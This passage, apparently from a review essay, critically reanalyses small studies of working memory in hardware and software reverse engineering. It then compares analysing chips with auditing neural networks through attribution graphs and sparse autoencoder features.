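With only seven people, this estimate is very uncertain. To find a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true correlations that fit the data, statisticians convert *r* to

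*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* people. Here *z* is −0.53 and the standard error is 0.5, so the interval for *z* is −0.53 ± 1.96 × 0.5, or −1.51 to 0.45. Converting back gives correlations from −0.91 to 0.42. So a high working-memory score might be a great advantage, make no difference, or even go with slower work.

P6 strongly affects the result. This student had by far the lowest score but still finished slightly faster than average. Without P6, the correlation is −0.88, with an interval from −0.99 to −0.23. Becker and colleagues suggest that something like stress, anxiety or a neural disorder may have lowered P6's score. They report no evidence that any of these applied, and leaving out the one person who doesn't fit makes almost any trend look stronger.

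There are other possible explanations for P6. The researchers chose students who had done well in the course, so one with a low working-memory score probably had some other strength that made up for it. P6 also inspected only 20 components by hand, the fewest of anyone. Perhaps this student relied more on scripts to keep track of information, although one person's habits are weak evidence for that.

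The strongest evidence for the working-memory result comes from comparing the students' rank order instead of their exact scores, which reduces the influence of P6's unusually low score. The rank correlation is −0.88 even with P6 included, and chance alone would produce one that strong less than one time in twenty. But there were three test scores and several reasonable ways to analyse each, so anyone who picks the strongest result afterwards will overestimate the evidence.

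Working memory hardly stands out from the other scores in its ordinary correlation with solution time. The correlation for processing speed is almost the same, at −0.47, and the one for perceptual reasoning is −0.34. Becker and colleagues write that the plots for these two scores did not show results comparable to those for working memory. The rank correlations partly support this, since the one for processing speed is only −0.45. Still, seven people are too few to separate the effects of abilities that often occur together.

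The solution times are also rough. The students worked whenever they liked over two weeks, and the researchers subtracted only periods of inactivity longer than 60 minutes. A 50-minute lunch would therefore count as work, while 70 minutes spent planning the next script on paper would count as a break. The recordings also don't capture what students wrote on paper, which is a serious gap for studying working memory.

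### How many people a reliable test would need

A common standard is that a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation and only a 5% chance of finding one where none exists. The number of people needed is then about

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / *z*)² + 3

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. The sign of the correlation makes no difference. For a correlation of 0.49, *z* is 0.53 and *n* comes to 31. For a correlation of 0.3, *z* is 0.31 and *n* comes to 85. Turning the formula round shows that a study of seven people is reliable only if the true correlation is about 0.89 or stronger, which would be extraordinary for a single ability and a task as complicated as this one.

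The larger sample is the safer target, because when a small study draws attention to a trend, the true effect is often weaker than the one it found. Even 31 trained reverse engineers would be hard to recruit, given that only 14 of the 22 volunteers finished the course with complete data. Partly for this reason, the group later built a game for controlled experiments. Becker, Walendy and colleagues (2023) describe it in *REVERSIM*.

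A larger study of the same kind would still not show that working memory causes people to finish sooner. Students with high scores might also have learned more during the course or had more programming practice. Researchers could measure and control for both, but the students might also differ in ways the researchers hadn't thought of.

### Two versions of the abstract

The abstract of *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2020) has two versions, one of which makes a stronger claim about working memory. On the website of USENIX, which ran the conference, Becker and colleagues write that their results indicate that working memory "plays a role" in solving hardware reverse engineering problems efficiently. In the later version of the paper and on their institute's website, they write that their "descriptive results" indicate that it "might play a role". The abstracts otherwise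 differ only by a corrected spelling mistake.

The weaker wording fits the evidence much better. In the later version, Becker and colleagues say that statistical analysis was impossible with so few people and that they can only hypothesise about working memory. They nevertheless propose designing chips to overload an attacker's working memory, if larger studies confirm the link. Ruhr University Bochum, where much of the work took place, is similarly careful in describing a follow-up project that began in 2022. It calls the findings exploratory and writes that working memory "may have an impact on speed".

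### A second analysis of the recordings

Three years later, the same group analyzed the watermark task more closely in *The anatomy of hardware reverse engineering* (Wiesen, Becker and colleagues, 2023). They used iterative open coding, labeling each of 2,445 log entries from the eight students and the expert by what the person was doing and revising the labels as they went. From these labels they built a hierarchical model of problem solving, in which broad steps contain smaller ones. This model is much more detailed than the three phases, which record only when a person reached each milestone.

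Wiesen and colleagues also report that two of the students solved the task in about the same time as the expert. Based on the earlier figures, these were probably P8 and P3, who took seven and 24 minutes longer than the expert. P3 is the student without a working-memory score, so one of the two best student performances provides no evidence for or against the working-memory explanation.

Wiesen and colleagues suggest that success may depend on both expertise and cognitive abilities. This is plausible, but their analysis adds no one to the seven people with scores, so it doesn't make the correlation more certain. It also relies on HAL's recordings, which don't show why students did what they did. A student who opens the same component for the third time may have forgotten what was in it or may be checking a new idea.

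A team that included Elson and Rummel (2024) used eye tracking to record where people looked during chip reverse engineering tasks. Participants also said what they were thinking as they worked and gave another report immediately afterwards.

### How software reverse engineers keep track of what they learn

Software reverse engineers also have more to keep track of than they can remember. They work out what a program does from its machine code, without the more readable source code. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, interviewed 16 of them, all with at least three years of experience. Each picked a program they had recently analysed, and most repeated the analysis on a shared screen while an interviewer asked questions.

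Votipka and colleagues found three phases here as well. Analysts first get an overview of the program, then scan the parts that look promising, and finally run small experiments to answer specific questions. Unlike the phases of the watermark task, the last two form a loop, because each answer raises new questions and the analyst returns to scan more code. The analyst therefore has to store findings for a long time and find them again when they become relevant.

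Most participants stored their findings in the code itself. Fourteen of the 16 renamed variables, 14 took notes, and eight reconstructed the program's data structures. One found the instruction "call DWORD 40F880", which doesn't show what the function does. After working out that the function reads a file, this participant renamed it accordingly and could then understand any line that used it without having to remember or look up what it did.

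Another participant said of following a value through several changes, "I think usually I can hold in my head two operations", and would probably write down any more than that. This is one person's impression, but it may well be consistent with the usual estimate of three to five items, since someone who remembers two operations may also have to remember the value they apply to and the reason for looking at it. A third participant sometimes had to work out which values many variables could take, and did this mentally if possible. With ten or a hundred possibilities, this participant would use a solver, a program that searches for values that meet a list of conditions.

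Participants also avoided having to remember a lot. They read code line by line only when it was short and simple or when running the program would have been too much trouble, and nobody read more than 50 lines this way. Otherwise they ran the program and used a debugger, which can pause a program at any point, to see the values.

Retrieving information was harder when it was in another tool. Fourteen of the 16 participants had to transfer details by hand between the tool that displayed the code and the tool that ran it, and four put the two side by side to make this easier. All 16 preferred tools that show their results next to the relevant lines of code. Notes don't solve every problem either, as experienced reverse engineers had trouble managing their hypotheses and organising their results in another set of interviews, reported in *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering*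 (2020).

Votipka and colleagues' interviews show which aids experienced people use, but not how much the aids help. The participants retraced analyses that had taken them between several hours and several weeks. They already knew the results, so they may have left out notes that proved useless or facts they had forgotten and had to work out again.

For *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues recorded 72 people analysing two small programs they hadn't seen before. The participants had to find the input that would make each program print a success message. Together, the programs had 155 basic blocks (runs of instructions that the computer carries out from start to finish without branching). The study's website blurred every block except the one under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could tell which block a person was reading and for how long.

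All the participants returned to the same blocks repeatedly. The 33 whom Mantovani and colleagues classed as experts made an average of 1,368 visits to blocks, about nine per block. The 39 novices averaged 4,326 visits, about 28 per block. Experts dismissed 22% of the blocks after a single look of less than two seconds, compared with 7% for novices. In both groups, people who returned to blocks more often took longer to finish.

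Novices made more visits in total mainly because they took longer to understand the programs, 340 minutes on average compared with 92 for experts. These averages work out at about 13 visits a minute for novices and 15 for experts, so the higher total does not show that novices kept forgetting what they had read. The comparison is also partly circular, because the researchers used solution time to decide who counted as an expert. They classed anyone who took more than 172 minutes as a novice, whatever their background.

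The participants could write comments and rename variables and functions. Experts averaged 24 comments and 19 renamed variables, compared with 11 and 7 for novices, but the differences were not statistically significant. Mantovani and colleagues also found no significant link between these aids and performance, which seems to conflict with how widely Votipka's participants used them. The explanation may be that the programs were small (146 and 207 lines of source code), whereas some programs in Votipka's interviews had taken weeks to analyse. Mantovani and colleagues expect the aids to matter more with larger programs and when several people work together.

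The blurring makes the visits harder to interpret. With an ordinary tool, a reader who has forgotten a value can glance at another part of the screen, but here the reader had to move the mouse. Mantovani and colleagues accept that this may have made people rely more on memory. The blurring may also have turned some ordinary glances into recorded visits, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean that someone had a poor memory or grasp of the code.

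## Controlled experiments with small circuits and short programs

Controlled experiments can vary the difficulty of the circuit, which the watermark study could not do. The tasks then have to be small enough for people without months of training.

### Switches, lamps and gates

Lee and Johnson-Laird published an early set of five such experiments in 2013, in which people with no relevant training worked out how simple Boolean systems produced their outputs. Each component of a Boolean system is in one of two states, such as on or off. Walendy, Becker and colleagues explain in *I see an IC* (2024) that the solver has to find out how each component influences the output and how the components depend on each other.

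Dependence between parts could make a system harder to work out, as in a staircase light with a switch on each floor. Whether the downstairs switch turns the light on or off depends on the position of the upstairs switch, so the solver has to consider both switches and the light together. If each switch had its own light, the solver could deal with one switch and then forget it. Cognitive load theory predicts that the staircase light will be harder, even though both systems have two switches.

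Becker and colleagues question how far results from such simple tasks apply to real chips. They designed ReverSim, a browser game, to be closer to the real work but still accessible to beginners. Each task is a circuit diagram with three switches on the left, some AND, OR and NOT gates in the middle, and lamps or danger signs on the right. The player has to set the switches so that current reaches every lamp and no danger sign. Players lose points for a wrong answer and have to wait before trying again, which discourages them from trying all eight settings. They can draw on the circuit in three colours.

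To find out how realistic ReverSim is, Becker and colleagues had 14 professionals and researchers try five tasks and compare them with their own work. Most recognised methods they use on real netlists, such as starting at an output and tracing backwards, or assuming a value for one switch and checking whether it works. They said the tasks lacked memory elements, other types of gate, and the scripts they rely on for netlists with up to millions of gates. Some said the tasks resemble the manual analysis that remains after scripts have reduced a netlist to a manageable size. ReverSim therefore tests how well people read small circuits by eye, where working memory seems most likely to matter.

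The researchers then recruited 109 people online and gave them up to 75 minutes for 12 tasks. On average, these participants rated their knowledge of the subject as very low. The 99 who stayed to the end solved eight tasks on average, 4.5 of them at the first attempt. Random guessing would solve an average of two at the first attempt, because three of the eight switch settings work in each of the two easiest tasks and one of the eight works in each of the other ten. A second group, of 47 "intermediates", was mostly computer science students and people attending a workshop on chip reverse engineering.

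The table gives the range across tasks at each difficulty level. It includes only the 73 novices and 43 intermediates who did not run out of time.

| Tasks | Outputs | Gates | Novices who solved it | Novices right first time | Novices' median seconds | Intermediates right first time | Intermediates' median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 3 | 95–99% | 74–84% | 22–23 | 93–100% | 12–13 |
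| Medium | 2 | 7–9 | 85–97% | 25–66% | 81–124 | 60–93% | 52–113 |
| High | 3 | 12–18 | 56–77% | 23–36% | 153–210 | 70–77% | 101–170 |
| Medium with a disguised gate | 2 | 8 | 78–79% | 19–34% | 123–170 | 53–58% | 90–109 |

Larger circuits were clearly harder, but this doesn't show that they overloaded anyone's working memory. Suppose that players get each gate right with the same probability *a*, however large the circuit, and guess if they make a slip. If the circuit has *n* gates and a share *s* of the switch settings is correct, then

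P(right first time) = *a*ⁿ + (1 − *a*ⁿ) × *s*

For the low tasks, *n* is 3 and *s* is 3/8, so a success rate of 79% gives an *a* of about 0.87. The medium tasks average 8.25 gates and the high tasks 14.5, and *s* is 1/8 for both. The formula then predicts success rates of 41% and 25%, both within the ranges in the table. For the intermediates it predicts 87% and 79%, the second slightly too high. The model is rough, since a player can sometimes ignore part of a circuit, but it explains the decline without overload, because a larger circuit offers more chances for error. The novices' times also fit this explanation, since they took roughly 10 to 15 seconds per gate in both the medium and the high tasks.

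The number of gates can't fully explain how hard a circuit is. First-attempt success on the medium tasks varied by 41 percentage points, although all four circuits have between seven and nine gates. Becker and colleagues suggest looking at the layout, the number of connections and the types of gate. The number of intermediate results that a player has to hold in mind at once may also matter, but they did not count these. They also did not test whether notes help, since everyone had the drawing tools. Of the 99 novices, 74 used the tools and generally found them useful.

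The comparison with the intermediates is relevant to the idea that experts gain from recognising familiar patterns. After adjusting the success rates for the intermediates' better results overall, Becker and colleagues found that the intermediates did relatively well on the last two high tasks and relatively badly on the two tasks with a disguised gate. They suggest that the patterns the intermediates had learned may have saved them effort on ordinary circuits and misled them on unusual ones.

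The unadjusted figures give this explanation less support. Based on the midpoint of each range, the intermediates led by about 29 percentage points on the tasks with a disguised gate and by 31 on the ordinary medium tasks, so the disguise hardly reduced their lead. Their lead was larger on the high tasks, at about 44 points. Chunking could explain this, but so could better search habits or fewer slips. The intermediates were also 11 years younger on average, among other differences between the groups.

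### A test of speed, not of memory

Becker and colleagues measured only one mental ability with ReverSim, processing speed. In their test, the numbers from 1 to 90 are scattered over the screen, and the player clicks them in order as fast as possible. Novices who took longer tended to solve fewer circuits, with a rank correlation of −0.38. For a group of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.54 to −0.20, so the link is probably real but could be weak.

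Novices who clicked faster in the test were not much faster at solving circuits. Becker and colleagues compared test times with solution times for one of the medium tasks. The correlation was 0.21 among novices who solved it at the first attempt and 0.11 among all novices who solved it. Among intermediates, test time correlated more weakly with the number of tasks solved (−0.28) but more strongly with solution time (0.62 for first-attempt solvers and 0.42 for all solvers). These differences between the groups may be due to chance, because solution times were compared for only one task and there were fewer than 50 intermediates.

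These results are weak evidence about working memory. A player looking for 47 needs to remember little more than that the last number was 46, and spends most of the effort searching the screen. People who do well on one mental test often do well on others, so working memory may contribute to the correlation of −0.38, but so may reasoning ability or the willingness to concentrate for an hour on an unsupervised task.

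Becker and colleagues write that a working-memory test could be added to ReverSim, such as the n-back task, in which a person watches a series of items and must notice when one matches the item a fixed number of places earlier. They did not use it in these experiments, and Walendy and colleagues put working memory outside the scope of theirs. Neither study therefore adds to the seven working-memory scores from 2020, which Becker and colleagues still cite as their evidence that working memory may matter.

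### Disguised gates and "cognitive obfuscation"

Chip designers sometimes disguise gates to make a circuit harder to copy. An analyst with a microscope can see that a camouflaged gate is unusual, but not what it does. ReverSim shows a camouflaged gate as an ink blot. A covert gate looks like an ordinary gate but does something else.

Walendy and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 41 people at a university as they solved six ReverSim tasks. Two of the circuits contained a disguised gate, and in both, participants looked at that gate more than at the ordinary gates. Many spent a lot of time looking at the ink blot in one circuit, although they could solve the circuit without knowing what the blot did. By contrast, most of the 14 professionals told Becker and colleagues that they had solved such tasks without needing to think about the disguised gate.

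A long look at an ink blot doesn't show that the blot is taking up working memory. The viewer may be trying out possible functions, which would require holding several values in mind, or may just be curious.

The design of Walendy and colleagues' experiment provides slightly better evidence. They asked 20 participants to think aloud and the other 21 to work in silence. If the circuits had filled people's working memory, talking should have slowed them down, but solution times did not differ significantly. However, the groups were small, and people can talk less when a task gets difficult. Those thinking aloud averaged about 72 words a minute on the circuit with the covert gate, compared with 96 on the ordinary circuits. One said that thinking aloud and writing small notes made it easier to keep track of a strategy, while another found it hard to talk and think at the same time.

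The same researchers have proposed using such difficulties to protect chips. "Cognitive obfuscation", a term from a 2019 paper by Wiesen and colleagues, is meant to defeat the analyst's understanding, whereas ordinary obfuscation is meant to defeat the analyst's software. In one version, the designer makes a circuit that overloads the analyst's working memory. In another, which Walendy and colleagues suggest, the designer puts a few disguised gates in unimportant parts of the chip so that the analyst wastes time on them.

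The eye-tracking results at least partly support the distraction version, because people looked at a disguised gate even when they didn't need to. The results don't show how much time this takes. In ReverSim, novices took longer over medium circuits with a disguised gate than over those without one, but these were different circuits. Becker and colleagues had also revised these tasks after the professionals complained that solvers could ignore the disguised gates, so the extra time may have gone to necessary work rather than distraction.

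No experiment described here tests the working-memory explanation. A good test would compare circuits that have the same number and mix of gates but differ in how much the reader has to remember, such as a chain and a five-level tree with 31 gates each. If people made many more errors on the tree, and taking notes removed most of the extra errors, that would be strong evidence that memory was the problem.

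Even then, overloading working memory might not stop a determined attacker, who could easily write things down. In the watermark study, the students had the computer keep track of all 50 candidates for them.

### Keeping track of variables in a program

Short programs allow a more direct test, because the experimenter knows exactly which values a reader may have to remember. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) reports four experiments on tracing, which means working out in one's head what a program will do with particular values. Each experiment had 15 participants, recruited online, who had passed a short test of basic Python. They were told not to use pen and paper or any other memory aid.

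The first experiment tested memory alone. Participants saw ten statements such as "x = 4" for two seconds each and then had to give the value of every variable in random order. They recalled an average of 6.5 values when the variables were letters and 7.2 when they were common nouns, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Both averages are well above the usual estimate of three to five items. Lucky guesses account for less than half a value, since a guessed digit has only a one in ten chance of being right. The averages are probably high mainly because Crichton and colleagues did nothing to stop people from rehearsing or grouping the statements. Results also varied widely, and five of the 15 participants averaged nine or more with both letters and nouns. Some of these five may have had a good technique, but everyone worked unsupervised, so the researchers had to trust them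 not to write anything down.

In the second experiment, participants had to calculate as well as remember. They saw an 11-line program one line at a time and could not look back. Nearly every line defined a new variable by adding or subtracting two earlier ones. The program stopped at the first wrong answer, which came at line 7.9 on average. Crichton and colleagues subtracted two from this to estimate that people could hold 5.9 variables. This was not significantly lower than in the first experiment, so they found no evidence that simple arithmetic reduces the number of variables people can hold.

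Their estimate may be too high, because each line uses only two of the earlier variables and a participant can complete it after forgetting some of the others. If the variables are drawn at random, someone who can hold exactly five and never miscalculates will fail at about line 8 on average, and subtracting two would overestimate that person's capacity as six. But nearly half the mistakes looked like arithmetic errors, which ended some attempts before memory ran out and so would lower the estimate. The figure of 5.9 is therefore compatible with a capacity of about five but doesn't establish it.

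Crichton and colleagues could explain 53 of the 101 mistakes as swaps, in which a participant used one variable's value in place of another's, and classed the other 48 as miscalculations. For example, if x is 7, t is 6 and b is 13, then x − b is −6, and someone who answers 1 has probably used the value of t instead of b. The swaps fit Oberauer's finding that people often remember the right items but mix up which belongs where.

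The swaps also came later in the program than the miscalculations, typically at line 7 rather than line 3 or 4. This would be expected if swaps become more common as memory fills up, but the classification method would produce some of this pattern anyway. With six variables, there are many possible swaps, so a random error is much more likely to match one of them than it is at line 3.

### Reading forwards and reading backwards

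The other two experiments were closer to the work of an analyst, because participants could look at the program as often as they liked. The third used the same kind of blurred display as the study by Mantovani and colleagues. Each program had seven lines, like this one:

| Line | Statement |
|---|---|
| 1 | a = 5 |
| 2 | b = 2 |
| 3 | c = a − b |
| 4 | d = 4 |
| 5 | e = 1 |
| 6 | f = d + e |
| 7 | g = c − f |

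Some people read from the top down, as a computer would, and remembered the values as they went. Others started with the last line, saw that they needed c and f, and went back to find them. Crichton and colleagues call these the linear and on-demand strategies. People used the on-demand strategy in 55% of the trials, and nine of the 12 participants whose data the researchers kept used one strategy at least 70% of the time.

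On-demand readers returned to each line an average of 1.37 more times than linear readers. Crichton and colleagues treat these returns as failures of memory and conclude that remembering one's place in a chain of unfinished calculations is harder than remembering the values of variables. The count for the four-gate switch is consistent with this conclusion, since tracing back from the output required holding up to five items in memory, compared with at most four when working forwards.

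However, as with the visits that Mantovani and colleagues counted, people may go back for reasons other than forgetting. Someone who starts at line 7 and works out that c is 3 can return to line 7 to see what comes next, without having tried to remember it.

One of Crichton and colleagues' conclusions doesn't match their results. They expected linear readers to forget mostly the simple assignments, such as "a = 5", and on-demand readers to forget mostly the calculations, such as "c = a − b". They write that the results confirmed both predictions. But both groups returned more often to the calculations, linear readers by an average of 0.63 visits, so the results support only the prediction for on-demand readers.

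Professionals who tried ReverSim described reading backwards as common practice, probably because it lets them skip irrelevant elements, even if it takes more memory. Walendy and colleagues included a circuit with two outputs in which the path to the lamp determines all three switches, so a player who starts at the lamp can ignore the rest. In the first 20 seconds, people who started there looked at each element on that path for an average of 1.44 seconds, and at each of the other elements for 0.52 seconds. In Crichton and colleagues' programs, every line affected the answer, so there was nothing to skip. In a netlist with thousands of irrelevant gates, being able to skip them could easily justify the extra memory load.

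The fourth experiment replaced the seven lines with a set of functions, which are named pieces of program that can use each other's results. Participants saw one function at a time and clicked on a name to see another. The names were in random order, so participants could no longer start at the top line and read down. Crichton and colleagues classed 54% of the attempts as linear, which here meant only that the participant did not open the main function first. They found no significant difference in return visits between the strategies. Reading forwards seems to save memory only when the display puts the steps in a useful order.

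None of the four experiments compared tracing with scores on a separate working-memory test, so the results are evidence about the limit everyone shares, not about who makes a better analyst. The ban on notes also makes the results hard to apply to real work. Crichton and colleagues expect that pen and paper would have changed many of the results significantly. Programmers have reason to take notes because some functions in Python's standard library have up to 18 variables in use at once. The experiments did not measure how often an analyst with a notebook still has to rely on memory.

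### Simpler graphs and extra diagrams

Another approach is to change the display and see whether people do better. Smits (2022), in *Enhancing Binary Analysis through Cognitive Load Theory*, redesigned a graph that software reverse engineers use to see how a program moves from one block of instructions to the next. Smits's "proximity view" leaves out most of the instructions but keeps function calls, the variables and constants passed to them, and the graph's familiar layout. Smits expected the filtering to remove unnecessary load and the familiar layout to make the rest easier to take in.

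Smits tested the view on 41 people, from students with little experience to professionals, who had to solve three reverse engineering challenges. Those with the new view solved significantly more challenges and understood the programs better, but those who succeeded with it took longer on average than those who succeeded without it. The view may have enabled weaker participants to solve challenges they would otherwise have failed, and their slow solutions would have raised the average even if the view slowed no one down.

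The result is encouraging for designers of such tools, but it doesn't show why the view helped, because displaying fewer instructions leaves less to remember and also less to search. Participants also said that the view left out some relevant information, a common drawback of filtering.

The theory behind the design is open to interpretation. Smits argues that a familiar layout increases germane load, but *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* (Brown, Mulder and Mulder, 2024), a survey of research on understanding programs without their source code, describes it as a way to reduce that load. This disagreement shows why some critics consider the theory impossible to refute.

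Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari (2026), in *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection*, did measure working memory. Their task resembled an audit in that participants had to search a document for flaws and explain them. The 38 participants, all master's students in software engineering, inspected descriptions of what two video games should do, using a checklist of 15 points, such as whether each requirement is clear and whether any two conflict. In two sessions a week apart, each student inspected one description as text alone and the other with a diagram of how the system works.

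Broccia and colleagues measured working memory by having the students memorise series of two to five digits while judging whether equations were correct. They also tested how well the students could recognise rotated objects. They scored the students' success in finding flaws from 0 to 1, penalising both missed flaws and false alarms. The students averaged 0.47 with text alone and 0.46 with the diagram. Working-memory scores on their own had no significant effect on how many flaws the students found or how well they explained them.

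Broccia and colleagues give more weight to a combined effect of the diagram, working memory and rotation ability. They conclude that students who scored high on both tests found flaws less accurately with the diagram but explained them better. For finding flaws, this effect had a p-value of 0.077, which counts as significant only because the researchers set the threshold at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. At least half the students had a perfect rotation score, which leaves little variation for estimating the influence of rotation ability.

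Their published coefficients suggest a simpler reading. If *R* is the rotation score and *W* the working-memory score, both between 0 and 1, the diagram changes the accuracy of finding flaws by

−3.75 + 4.017*R* + 5.17*W* − 5.537*RW*

For a student with a perfect rotation score, this comes to 0.267 − 0.367*W*. The diagram therefore adds about 0.10 for the student with the lowest working-memory score, 0.45, and subtracts about 0.10 for one with a perfect score. Broccia and colleagues suggest that the high scorers tried to process too much at once. The diagram may also have served as external memory, which helped students who needed it but gave the others more to read. The effect is too uncertain to decide between these explanations.

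The combined effect on the quality of the explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.0013). This result is also doubtful, because the typical student already had the top mark of 4 with or without the diagram, and the analysis treated each student's two sessions as if they came from different people. The coefficients also imply that the diagram helped less as working memory increased among students with a perfect rotation score, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that it helps people who are strong in both abilities.

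Broccia and colleagues found no main effect of working memory, which is the result that matters most for choosing auditors. They also describe an earlier experiment by Sharif and colleagues, which found only weak and inconsistent correlations between the same two abilities and success in finding defects. Neither result rules out a modest advantage. By the formula for sample sizes, a simple comparison of 38 people would reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.44 or stronger.

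## How chips and neural networks differ as objects to analyse

None of the working-memory experiments described so far involved a neural network. Their results are more likely to apply to auditors if networks resemble chips in how much there is to read, how easily a reader can learn the parts, and how far a reader can trust the tools.

### Size

A modern chip contains between hundreds of thousands and billions of transistors, according to Karadağ and colleagues. Transistors are tiny switches, and a few of them make up a gate. Published analyses often deal with much smaller chips. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023) reverse engineered an FPGA in the iPhone 7 that controls the vibration users feel when they press the home button. An FPGA is a chip that takes on a particular circuit when the device loads a configuration file. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand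 a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and other early home computers.

The size of a neural network can be measured by its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or by the features that a sparse autoencoder learns from it. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe attribution-graph software for open models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder's set of features is called its dictionary, and researchers choose how large to make it. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older commercial model.

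| What the reader analyses | Size |
|---|---|
| A ReverSim circuit | 3 to 18 gates |
| The MOS 6502 | 3,510 transistors |
| The netlist in the watermark study | 4,653 components |
| The iPhone 7 chip | 5,046 gates |
| A modern chip | Hundreds of thousands to billions of transistors |
| An open model with attribution-graph software | 1 to 4 billion parameters |
| The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million features |
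| Features in that dictionary active on one token | 235 on average |
| The pruned attribution graph for one acronym prompt | 27 to 236 nodes |

Only about one in 128,000 of the 30 million features is active on a given token, and pruning removes most of the active ones, so an auditor never has to read all 30 million at once. With the default settings, the acronym graph has 55 nodes, which makes it closer in size to a ReverSim circuit than to the iPhone chip.

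A netlist describes everything a chip can do, while an attribution graph covers a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare the graph to the trace of a single run of a program. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To find the general method, an auditor has to compare many graphs and remember or write down what the earlier ones showed.

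Making the diagram smaller also loses more information for a neural network than for a chip. A reverse engineer who draws twenty gates as one adder loses little, because the adder's inputs still determine its output. When Ameisen and colleagues pruned the acronym graph from 236 nodes to 27, the share of important influences it accounted for fell from 87% to 58%.

### Familiar modules and learned features

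Experts can remember a circuit in chunks only if they keep meeting the same patterns. Chips repeat patterns because designers use a fixed library of gates and reuse modules such as adders and counters. On the iPhone chip, adders typically include a chain of special gates that carry a digit from one bit to the next, so Klix and colleagues could find adders by searching for these chains. Their programs grouped 3,251 gates into 313 chunks: 35 arithmetic structures, 118 registers (groups of memory elements that store one number) and 160 groups of multiplexers.

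Software can detect some patterns in a chip without prior information about its design. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014) describes an algorithm that sorted the transistors in part of the MOS 6502 by their positions and connections. It found several types that chip designers would recognise.

Real chips can be less orderly than this. The software that turns a design into gates merges logic from neighbouring modules and duplicates some circuits, so two adders may look quite different. Control logic, which decides what the chip does next, was especially hard to analyse. In the iPhone chip, more than 5,000 gates formed a single web in which every gate could affect every other, and Klix and colleagues had to sort out most of the control logic by hand. They later tried improved programs on six other designs, and the programs identified between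 1% and 91% of the gates that don't store data as arithmetic. The lowest figures were for processors, partly because they contain less arithmetic and more control logic.

Neural networks have no library of standard parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the features that a sparse autoencoder finds are canonical, meaning that they form a unique and complete parts list in which no feature divides into smaller ones.

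Researchers trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. To test whether a small dictionary was complete, they added features from a larger one. If the autoencoder then rebuilt the network's activity more accurately, the added features must have carried information that the small dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

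The larger dictionaries had a different fault, which was that they tended to include combinations of features instead of the separate parts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape, but two have to be active at once, such as "blue" and "square". With nine features, one for each combination, only one has to be active, and training favours having fewer active features. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the features of a 49,152-feature dictionary. It divided a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Overall, the parts explained only 55% of the variation among the features, so they are not a complete list of basic units either.

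The choice of dictionary therefore affects how many items an auditor has to consider together. A large dictionary does some of the chunking in advance, since "blue square" is one item instead of two, but it also gives the auditor more to learn. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary needs 20 features to list them separately and 100 to list every combination. What an auditor learns about one dictionary may be of limited use with another. Leask and colleagues, who studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

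The type of dictionary also affects how many steps a graph shows. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and drew its attribution graph with two types of dictionary. When each feature could act on only one layer, or stage, of the model, the graph contained a chain of seven steps about Copenhagen. When features could act on several layers, the chain collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter version is easier to follow, but it hides a process that the original model may use, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other.

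Features are also less dependable than gates. A gate always follows its rule, but a feature for harmful requests may miss some of them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automated test of how clear their meaning is, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts. Features in larger dictionaries responded less reliably on average. These figures may not hold for all features, because they had to leave out rare features and those that didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled.

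Some patterns recur across models. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku and a much smaller model use the same structure to add two-digit numbers. Some features estimate the size of the sum, others work out its last digit, and the model combines the two. Lindsey and colleagues report that other groups have reproduced many of the original findings in small open models. An experienced auditor might therefore learn to recognise kinds of feature, such as those that promote a particular next word, even when the individual features are new.

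However, part of this similarity may come from the method. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs show features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the dictionaries "shatter" the geometric structure. If so, an auditor could become good at recognising patterns that are partly created by the tool.

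### Errors in what the tools show

The netlist that Klix and colleagues recovered from the iPhone chip had 36 wires with a missing start or end, which is less than 1% of the total if each gate drives about one wire. The team repaired these wires by hand once they understood the surrounding circuit. They placed an adapter between the chip and the phone's circuit board, recorded the signals going in and out, and fed the inputs into a simulation of the netlist. They used the simulation to work out the chip's algorithm, rewrote it as a Python script, and checked the script's results against the recorded outputs. This is strong evidence that the analysis is right for the recorded signals, but the check could miss a hidden function that those signals never trigger.

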